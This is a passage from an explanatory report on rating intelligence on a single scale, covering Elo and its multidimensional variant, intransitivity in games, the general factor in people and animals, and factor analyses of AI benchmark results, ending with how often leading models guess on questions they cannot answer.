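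Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues also introduced, keeps the cyclic part instead of discarding it. In its simplest form, each competitor has a rating r and two further numbers, u and v, that describe its style:

log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + (u_i v_j − v_i u_j)

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the bracket, so a style that helps one side hurts the other equally. If all three minds in the three-task cycle have the same rating and their (u, v) points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, the formula gives each mind 67 per cent against the next.

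Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go system, and another Go program called Zen. Three of these programs formed a cycle. A version using AlphaGo's value network (which estimates who is winning) beat a version using its policy network (which proposes moves) 70 per cent of the time. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60 per cent of the time.

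| Match | Actual (%) | Elo (%) | Multidimensional Elo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70 | 41 | 72 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| Zen beats value version | 60 | 42 | 55 |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while multidimensional Elo gets all three right. But multidimensional Elo uses three numbers for each program, 24 in all, to describe 28 pairings, so a close fit is not surprising.

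Predicting results left out of the fit is a harder test. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20 per cent of the entries in tables of results from many games and predicted them with a related model. The model gives each player two numbers, which act as strength and consistency when a game is transitive. Consistency multiplies the gap in strength, so a consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The model predicted the hidden results better than Elo on average, with the largest gains in games known for cycles. On randomly generated tables, the extra numbers made predictions worse because they fitted noise.

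### How badly do real results break the rule?

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that results in many real game data sets depart significantly from the Bradley-Terry model, but that Elo still predicts them well. It attributes this to most players having few recorded games. A more flexible model can then lose more accuracy by fitting luck than it gains by describing cycles.

Intransitivity also varies by game. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies. The main component in their analysis was fully transitive for chess pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

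For language models, the cyclic part is small. Xing measured it in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models, where it made up 4.2 per cent of the table by squared log-odds. Voting noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and more than 3.5 per cent only one time in twenty. So the results do depart from a single scale, but most of the apparent cyclic part is noise. The cause of the departure is uncertain, because the votes mix different people and requests, which can produce cycles even when every judge is attentive.

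Extra dimensions barely improve predictions on these votes. Bakshi and colleagues compared plain Bradley-Terry with more flexible models, including one that gives each AI model several extra numbers. The flexible models that learned the exceptions from the votes alone reduced the average prediction error by at most about 0.02 per cent, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs they had not been fitted to. Information about which AI models were related improved predictions more. The safest way to compare two versions of one AI model is to collect direct votes between them. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave their win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points however many there were.

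Cycles are easier to find on single requests than in overall results. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked AI judges to compare answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent preferences on 4 to 8 per cent of requests, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23 per cent. But averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all requests, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, left no cycles among 20 models.

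Because milder violations remained, rankings that compared every model with a single baseline depended on which baseline was used. Xu and colleagues instead compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

Cycles also turn up among language models. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports some in a tournament of five board games, in which different models led at different games. But the tournament had only three full rounds, and luck can easily produce a cycle in so few rounds. Among three equally good players, a cycle appears by chance one time in four if every pairing has a winner.

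### Spinning tops

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at DeepMind asked which level of skill has the most cycles. They studied nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a small board, Go and Quoridor, each on two small board sizes, and StarCraft II.

For the board games, the researchers built about 1,000 players per game from standard search programs. The players differed in how far they looked ahead and in their random choices, and some tried to lose. For StarCraft II, the researchers used 900 players from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. They then tabulated the results between all the players of each game.

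Nash clustering sorts players into levels of skill. It first finds an equilibrium mix of players, one that no single player beats on average. The players in that mix form the top cluster. The method then removes them and repeats the search on the rest until nobody is left. A small cluster means a few players dominate their level, while a large one means many players at that level counter each other.

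In all nine games, the clusters were small among the strongest and weakest players and largest in between, like the shape of a spinning top. The worst players lose to almost everyone, and the best have few weaknesses that an opponent can exploit with a particular style. Players in between can be good in many different ways. Some games from game theory did not have this shape. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top, because a strong player has to be unpredictable.

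The shape depends partly on which players are included. The programs built to lose help form the narrow bottom of the spinning top, and few real players resemble them. In StarCraft II, later players had trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest lost to nearly everyone.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, later found the same shape in records of more than a billion online games between human players, with cycles most common at middle ratings. The peak was in the most crowded part of the rating scale, between about 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues think cycles make it harder for players to improve there, though the overlap alone does not show this. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

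In Xu and colleagues' study of AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo was most often inconsistent when the three models it compared were close in ability. This fits the idea that players on the same level counter each other, but it does not test whether cycles become rarer at the highest levels.

If general problem-solving has the same shape, a single rating should order very weak and very strong minds more reliably than those in between. Small board games have a known best way to play, which marks the top of the scale, but open-ended problem-solving has no such marker, so the best current AI system could be near the top or still in the wide middle.

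### Can one mind be better without a single dimension?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the more basic objection in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Minds combine many kinds of thinking, each with its own range. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, but neither fact places it above or below people on a single scale.

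One mind can be better than another overall, even though the objection is right that abilities can differ in many ways. If X does at least as well as Y on every task and better on at least one, X dominates Y. We can make this comparison without weighting the tasks or measuring them in a common unit. Dominance can't form cycles, because if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z. A machine that did at least as well as people on every task, and better on at least one, would be smarter than humans in a clear sense, however many dimensions intelligence has.

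Dominance can rank some minds in practice. A person with a calculator does at least as well on every task as the same person without one, provided the calculator never distracts them. But a single exception is enough to rule out dominance. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software engineering, so neither dominates the other.

Exceptions also become more likely as the set of tasks grows. Suppose X has a 90 per cent chance of being better than Y at each task, independently of the others. X then has a 35 per cent chance of being better at all of them if there are ten tasks, but only a 0.5 per cent chance if there are fifty. A broader test measures general ability better, but it leaves more pairs of minds unranked. The problem is much smaller if abilities are strongly correlated, because a mind that is ahead on some tasks is then likely to be ahead on the rest.

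A better mind can score lower on one task by luck, so an evaluator has to check whether the weaker mind is ahead on any task by more than luck would explain. Even when dominance holds, it provides only an ordinal scale, which ranks minds without measuring the gaps between them.

When neither mind dominates, an evaluator can still report which weightings favour each one. In the earlier example, mind A scored 90 and 40 on two tasks and mind B scored 60 on both, so A ranks higher whenever the first task gets more than 40 per cent of the weight. People who disagree about the exact weights but all give the first task at least half will agree that A is more able. If their weights fall on both sides of 40 per cent, the scores don't determine which mind is more able.

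## Does ability on one task predict ability on others in people and animals?

Spearman found the positive manifold in pupils' results. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues call it a robust finding that holds for many kinds of test and in many populations.

How much this helps a rating depends on the strength of the correlation. Suppose two people take two tests, and scores on both follow a bell curve. If the tests do not correlate at all, whoever does better on the first has an even chance of doing better on the second. The chance rises to 56 per cent at a correlation of 0.2, 67 per cent at 0.5 and 80 per cent at 0.8. (For a correlation r, it is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.)

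### Extracting a general factor

*Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank* gives the correlations between four tests taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The paper scores two of the tests by slowness and errors, which makes some of its correlations negative. In this report's table, a higher score always means better performance.

| | Number memory | Reasoning | Reaction speed | Visual memory | Loading |
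|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number memory | 1 | 0.391 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning | 0.391 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.77 |
| Reaction speed | 0.130 | 0.180 | 1 | 0.123 | 0.49 |
| Visual memory | 0.124 | 0.190 | 0.123 | 1 | 0.50 |

The general factor, g, is the single dimension that best summarises such a table. The simplest way to find it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the four scores that has the most in common with all of them. Each test's first weight is the sum of the correlations in its row, which gives 1.65, 1.76, 1.43 and 1.44. A test with a larger sum shares more with the others, so it gets more weight. The next step is to multiply each column by its test's weight and add up the rows again to get new weights, repeating this until the proportions between the weights stop changing.

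The last column shows each test's loading, which is its correlation with the final weighted total. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variation that the total explains. The four squares average 0.40, so the first component explains 40 per cent of the variation in these tests.

The first component's share of the variance is less impressive than it sounds. With four unrelated tests, it would still be 25 per cent, because the component could be identical to one of them. The average correlation between the tests here is only 0.19. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, so a 40 per cent share implies an average correlation of 0.2 with four tests but 0.33 with ten.

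Factor analysis in the strict sense models only the correlations between tests and leaves out whatever is unique to each test. If a single factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.36, 0.53, 0.34 and 0.36 reproduce five of the six correlations in the table to within 0.01. For number memory and reasoning they predict 0.19, but the actual correlation is 0.39. These two tests must share something that the others lack, perhaps practice with numbers. On these loadings the general factor explains only 16 per cent of the variation, so the share attributed to g depends heavily on the method.

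### Broad and narrow abilities

In human test batteries, the general factor, g, typically explains about 40 per cent of the variation in scores, according to Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) in *The evolution of general intelligence*. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) put the share at about half in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. The rest comes from narrower abilities and from factors specific to single tests.

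In 1993, the psychologist John Carroll analysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged human abilities in three layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as memory and speed in the middle, and g at the top. The lower layers describe patterns such as the extra link between number memory and reasoning. The widely accepted Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines this hierarchy with an older distinction between fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems by reasoning) and crystallised intelligence (using acquired skills and knowledge).

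Combining tests improves prediction up to a point. Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.33, so that the first component explains 40 per cent of the variance. The person who scores higher on one test will then score higher on another 61 per cent of the time. The person with the higher average across all ten will score higher on an eleventh test of the same kind 68 per cent of the time, and adding more tests to the average could not raise this above 70 per cent. So even in people, a general score often ranks two individuals wrongly on a particular new task. It is better at predicting broad outcomes. Burkart and colleagues report that g predicts school achievement, job performance and even health better than specific abilities do on their own.

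### Why do the tests correlate?

Spearman thought that a single mental energy lay behind performance on every test. Researchers have since proposed other single causes, including information-processing speed, working memory (the capacity to hold and use information briefly) and brain size. Working memory correlates with g at 0.72 on average. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that such factors play a major role in intelligence, but note that researchers do not agree that any one of them is the single cause of g.

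Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed that test scores can correlate without a common cause. In Thomson's theory, the mind has many small independent components, and each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 components and each test uses 50 at random. Two tests then share 25 on average, half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5.

Some findings fit the theory poorly. It implies that tests with similar content should correlate most, but scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly. Some very narrow tests also have high loadings on g, although the theory implies that a narrow test should use few components.

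Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a related account, process overlap theory, in 2016. In their account, each test requires skills specific to its content as well as general processes, such as controlling attention. Different tests use overlapping sets of these general processes, and a weakness in one of them limits performance in a way that strength elsewhere cannot make up for.

In the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues, the correlations appear as a person grows up, because abilities help each other develop. A larger vocabulary helps a child reason, for example, and better reasoning helps the child learn words. They borrowed the mathematics from models of cooperating species:

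dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, drawing every limit independently and setting every M to 0.05. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. They correlate because the equations make each final ability proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits, and that sum is the same for all of one person's abilities. But the sum is not a single capacity, since different people may have a high total for different reasons, such as an excellent memory,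 a gift for language or a lack of weak points.

In a second simulation, the abilities had correlated limits, as if they shared a common cause, and did not help each other. The correlations were again near 0.5. The two versions are statistically equivalent, so no one can tell from test correlations which is right, however many people take the tests. Other versions of mutualism, such as one in which the helpful links between abilities form a circle, produce a distinctive pattern.

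A forecaster can use the correlation without knowing its cause. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the first will average half a standard deviation above the mean on the second, provided they come from the same population used to calculate the correlation. Explanations of the correlation differ mainly over how abilities develop and what happens when one changes.

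Studies that follow people over time can therefore help to distinguish them. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabulary at the start gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model described these changes better than a model based on g. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies cover only two abilities, and neither experimentally changed one ability to see whether the other also changed.

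### Why practice at one task does little for others

A correlation between two abilities does not mean that training one will improve the other.

The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on whether training in chess, music or working memory produces far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the ones practised. People improved at what they practised, but the apparent benefits for other abilities shrank towards zero in better-designed studies, in which the comparison group also did something new and engaging. Burkart and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that working-memory training can raise general intelligence (g), although some procedures fail and it is often unclear whether memory itself improved or people just learned better strategies. They cite an experiment with 29 mice in which such training raised g, largely by improving attention.

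Weak transfer is compatible with most of the explanations. If g comes from one capacity, practising chess may improve chess skill without improving that capacity. Even mutualism predicts only a small effect. In the simulation above, a lasting gain of one standard deviation in a single ability would eventually raise each of the others by a sixth of a standard deviation, although the abilities correlate at 0.5. A training study lasting a few weeks could easily miss that.

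Practice on the tested tasks can make a rating less useful for predicting ability on other tasks. A chess rating might help predict how well people reason if they have all played equally little, but it would be much less informative for someone who has studied openings for ten years.

General scores may also predict less among very able people. Spearman suggested that g explains less of the variation at high ability than at low ability, but later studies have had mixed results. Under process overlap theory, this could happen because lapses of attention rarely stop very able people from solving a problem, so their scores differ mainly because of skills specific to each test.

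### General factors within animal species

The same methods work on animals, if enough of them take enough tests. Most of the evidence comes from mice. A standard battery has five tasks, in which mice learn to associate a signal with danger, avoid something unpleasant, find their way through a maze, tell odours apart and locate a platform in a pool of water. In one study of 56 mice, the first factor explained 38 per cent of the variation, which would imply an average correlation of a little over 0.2 between the five tasks. Other studies usually report 30 to 40 per cent, but one study of 60 mice reported only 19 per cent and found no general factor.

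A mouse might do well on every task just because it is calmer or sees better. To check this, researchers gave 43 mice 21 more tests of traits such as swimming speed, balance, exploration and stress. The general factor correlated with exploration, but activity, senses and fear did not account for it. In another experiment, mice with high general scores were also better at finding efficient search strategies and at working out the meaning of a new item by exclusion. For these reasons, Burkart and colleagues consider g well established in rodents. They say that researchers have done far less of this checking in primates and birds.

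In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, on 11 tasks. Burkart and colleagues count the results as evidence for g. When 30 rhesus macaques were given six tasks, the first factor explained 48 per cent of the variation. But the macaques ranged from young adults to the very old, and their general scores fell with age. If old monkeys do worse at everything, a sample of mixed ages will show positive correlations between tasks even if the abilities of monkeys of the same age are unrelated.

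Two studies gave chimpanzees versions of the same test battery and got different results. One gave 13 tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor (g), and the result held when 86 of them took the tests again two years later. The other gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and found one factor for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social tasks. The same analysis also failed to find g in 105 human two-year-olds, so its failure to find g in chimpanzees is weak evidence that they lack it.

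Small samples are a problem throughout. If 16 animals are given six unrelated tasks, the first component will explain about a third of the variation by chance alone, so the 34 per cent that one study found in 16 New Zealand robins is unremarkable by itself. The share can be misleadingly high even without a general factor. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports a first component that explained 35 per cent of the variation in four measures in pheasants, although the correlations between those measures ranged from −0.17 to 0.24 and averaged 0.03.

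Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent range of 0.087 to 0.287. They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. At that correlation, whichever of two animals does better on one task also does better on another 56 per cent of the time.

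The average correlation is almost the same as in the four UK Biobank tests, so a low average doesn't by itself distinguish animals from people. Noise also lowers correlations. If half the variation in each task's results were luck, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. Abilities may be less strongly correlated in animals than in people, or researchers may be measuring animals' abilities less reliably, and we can't tell which from the average.

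### Ranking whole species

Differences between species need separate evidence from differences within a species, because two species can differ even if the members of each are identical. Researchers call a general factor across species G, and one among individuals of the same species g.

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (2006), Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson combined published experiments on 24 genera of primates (a genus is a group of closely related species). The experiments used 30 procedures of nine types. In one type, an animal had to get food off a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing the food away. In another, the animal had to remember where an experimenter had hidden a reward.

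Few genera took part in any one procedure, so the calculation had to link them through shared tests. Deaner and colleagues modelled the performance of genus i in procedure j as

Zᵢⱼ = θᵢ + ηᵢ,g(j) + εᵢⱼ

where θ is the genus's general ability, η is its special strength or weakness at that type of problem, and ε is luck. The genus with the better Z ranks higher in that procedure, as in Thurstone's law.

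General ability alone ordered 194 of 229 pairs correctly, or 85 per cent. Adding special strengths did not raise that number, and none of them was statistically significant. Great apes did better overall than every other group, with some exceptions. In one procedure, for example, macaques beat chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans.

The 85 per cent overstates how well the scale would predict new experiments, because the researchers fitted it to the same 229 comparisons. They also left out procedures that showed no difference between genera, and some rankings relied on very few animals. One memory experiment included just one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. With so little data, the researchers could have missed real specialisation, but the consistency across different types of problem is still good evidence that some primates are better than others at a wide range of tasks.

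A 2007 follow-up found that G rises with brain size. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* reports a similar link across 41 primate species, where memory scores rose with total brain size but not with brain size relative to body size. But brain size can't replace testing for comparisons across a wider range of animals. In an account by Grand Valley State University, Deaner points out that elephants and whales have larger brains than people but hardly seem smarter.

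### A factor in each species does not make a common scale

Studies that pool individuals from several species should be the most direct test of a common scale, but they give it the least support. One study of 23 great apes from four species found no general factor, although some animals did well across tasks. Another study, which gave 17 tasks to 99 animals from seven primate species, found neither g nor G.

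Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual results are noisier than species averages, and that species close in general ability may differ mainly in their specialities. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues also treat the mismatch as an anomaly to explain (*General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, 2017). Others doubt the whole approach. Arden and Zietsch question ranking species by cognitive ability at all (*An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, 2017). Shuker, Barrett and colleagues call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" (*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, 2017). That objection matters more for explaining how minds evolved than for predicting results, since a statistical summary can predict well without being a trait.

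Scores on two tasks can rise together within each species but be negatively correlated when the species are pooled. In an invented example, three jays score 8, 9 and 10 at finding food they hid last week, and 2, 3 and 4 at following a pointing finger. Three dogs score 2, 3 and 4 at the first task, and 8, 9 and 10 at the second. Within each species the correlation is perfect, because an animal that scores one point higher on one task also scores one point higher on the other. Across all six animals it is −0.86. A general score would rank the animals correctly within each species, but whether it put jays above dogs would depend only on the weight given to each task.

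Real species show a milder form of this. In one comparison, chimpanzees and two-year-old children did equally well on physical problems, but the children did better on social ones.

A general factor therefore describes a population, and the loadings depend on how the members of that population differ. Reasoning has the highest loading in the UK Biobank table because of how British volunteers vary, so the table doesn't justify giving reasoning the most weight when rating crows. Putting dissimilar minds on one scale would require showing that the correlations also hold across kinds of mind. Deaner and colleagues have some evidence of this for primates, which they chose partly because most rely on sight and are good with their hands. That evidence does not extend to crows or octopuses, or to AI models, whose abilities need to be tested separately.

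## Does ability on one task predict ability on others in AI systems?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. At that level, a model that outscores another on one benchmark also outscores it on a second roughly three times in four. This gives some support to a common scale, but the correlation could have several causes, and only some of them would let a score predict results on new kinds of task.

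### One factor or three?

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together these explained 82 per cent of the variation in results. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). The statistical fit was poor, as expected with barely more models than tasks.

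Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies, and kept 591. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests of people. A general factor explained 66 per cent of the variation. Part of the difference from people may be that a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores are less noisy. The average correlation was lower, at 0.63, on the six shortest tests.

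Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent.

Most later studies also found one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used only cybersecurity tasks.

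| Study | AI models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95 |

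The first row looks like an exception mainly because Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which spreads the variation the tasks share across all three. Their tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so a single unrotated component would explain at least 58 per cent of the variation. The last row shows how high the share can go when all the tests come from one field and only ten models take them.

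The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. A factor study needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

### What remains after the first dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variation. The second was on the borderline of what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and to FrontierMath Tier 4. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

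A high score on the second component means that a model is worse at mathematics than its general level would suggest, so it does not show that Claude models are bad at mathematics. Principal component analysis makes the second component uncorrelated with the first. Since the first gives every benchmark a positive weight, the second must give some of them negative weights.

When five tests have nearly equal weights on the first component, removing that component leaves scores that must add up to almost zero for each model, which forces the average correlation between tests to about −0.25. Krakauer removed the first component from five such benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer took this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the arithmetic alone would produce about the same average. The pairs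 that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in which two dimensions capture the main variation. One number therefore describes most of the differences between AI models on existing benchmarks, and a second describes a much smaller but real share.

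### Why a wide range of models strengthens the common factor

A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks, as with the macaques of mixed ages. Suppose that among models released in the same year, scores on two benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of only 0.2. Suppose also that general progress shifts both scores equally from year to year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. When several years are pooled, each benchmark has a variance of 100 + 25 = 125 and the covariance is 100 + 0.2 × 25 = 105, so the correlation rises to 0.84. With five such benchmarks, the first component would explain 87 per cent of the variation in the pooled sample but only 36 per cent within a year.

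Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of progress over time by subtracting the average trend from each benchmark. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive, so progress over time is not the whole explanation. But this adjustment does not remove differences in model size, which can be large even among models released on the same day.

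Krakauer also split the models by release date. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four later ones. This decline is the "fall" in the paper's title. It is weak evidence because, with only four models, the first component would explain about 60 per cent of the variation by chance even if the four tests were unrelated.

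We should also expect a weaker common factor among the best models, even if nothing about AI has changed. Their scores are closer together, so noise makes up more of the difference between them. Many of the scores are also near the maximum, which leaves little room for them to differ. And if researchers pick models for having a high total, they create a trade-off between tests. When two scores must add up to at least 160, a model with 70 on one test needs at least 90 on the other.

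*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top of a ranking can be unstable. They fitted a general factor to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, allowing for differences in size, training and submitter. The ranking on this factor correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's original ranking. About 90 per cent of models in the original top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the original top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent.

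The correlation in the wide sample is relevant to comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026. A general score will be much less helpful to someone choosing between this month's leading models, because the correlation is lower among models of similar strength.

### Why do benchmarks correlate?

One likely cause of the correlations between tasks is the scale of training. If larger training runs improve all abilities at once, the general factor should rise with the computing power used, and the correlations should shrink among models of equal scale. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the logarithm of training computation explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the first component. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose strongly with model size, while most abilities specific to one benchmark did not. The main exception was a test of knowledge,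 on which larger models improved more than their general ability predicted.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the second prediction on 4,395 models and 19 types of reasoning problem. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so size explains part of the pattern. The full effect of scale is probably larger, because the number of parameters doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on.

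Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. When Kearns added size and converted the scores with an S-shaped curve, that factor split into three, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But using the curve without adding size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent). The three factors can also correlate with one another, so they may still have a common cause. Even if a score does stand in for size, it can predict performance well as long as larger models are better at most tasks.

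Benchmarks could also correlate because most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that learned more from a broad collection would improve at many subjects together, although identical data would not by itself make one model better than another. This resembles Thomson's theory of overlapping mental components. If this explanation is right, correlations should weaken as developers add specialised data. The "Claudiness" dimension fits that prediction, since Anthropic has focused on agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks by itself. But no study described here varied the data while keeping the scale of training fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

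Benchmarks may also correlate because they resemble each other, in which case similar tests should correlate much more strongly than dissimilar ones. The correlations published by Ilić and Gignac average 0.91 among their seven tests of language and knowledge, and 0.64 between those tests and the five mathematics tests. Similarity clearly raises the average, although 0.64 is still high. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac accept that the narrow selection may have inflated their general factor. Epoch AI found a smaller effect in its own data, with median correlations of 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, though its page is inconsistent about which figure is which.

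Tuning models to benchmarks could raise or lower the correlation between their scores. If the best-funded developers prepare their models for every popular benchmark, scores will rise together without any broad gain in ability. If each developer prepares for different benchmarks, the rankings will disagree. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) provides some evidence for the second effect. It compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics word problems. The rankings agreed much more closely after every model had practised each task before being scored on it, so unequal familiarity had apparently hidden some of the agreement. The first effect is harder to detect, and the check by Ho and colleagues was inconclusive.

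Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

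The difference matters for forecasting because, in the deep world, a rising score means that AI is also improving at tasks nobody has tested. In the contingent world, a rising score shows progress only on tasks developers have worked on, and skills they have neglected could stay poor.

### Where the leading models differ

The leading models vary greatly in their ability to decline questions they cannot answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses on such questions. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

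Most benchmarks give a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, so they don't measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses 59 per cent of the time and gives about 24 wrong answers, while the other guesses 4 per cent of the time and gives about two. Their scores are equal, but someone who can't check the answers would much prefer the second model. The tendency to guess may be more a trainable habit than a limit on ability. Even so, anyone designing a general score has to choose how heavily to penalise wrong answers, and a different penalty could change the ranking.

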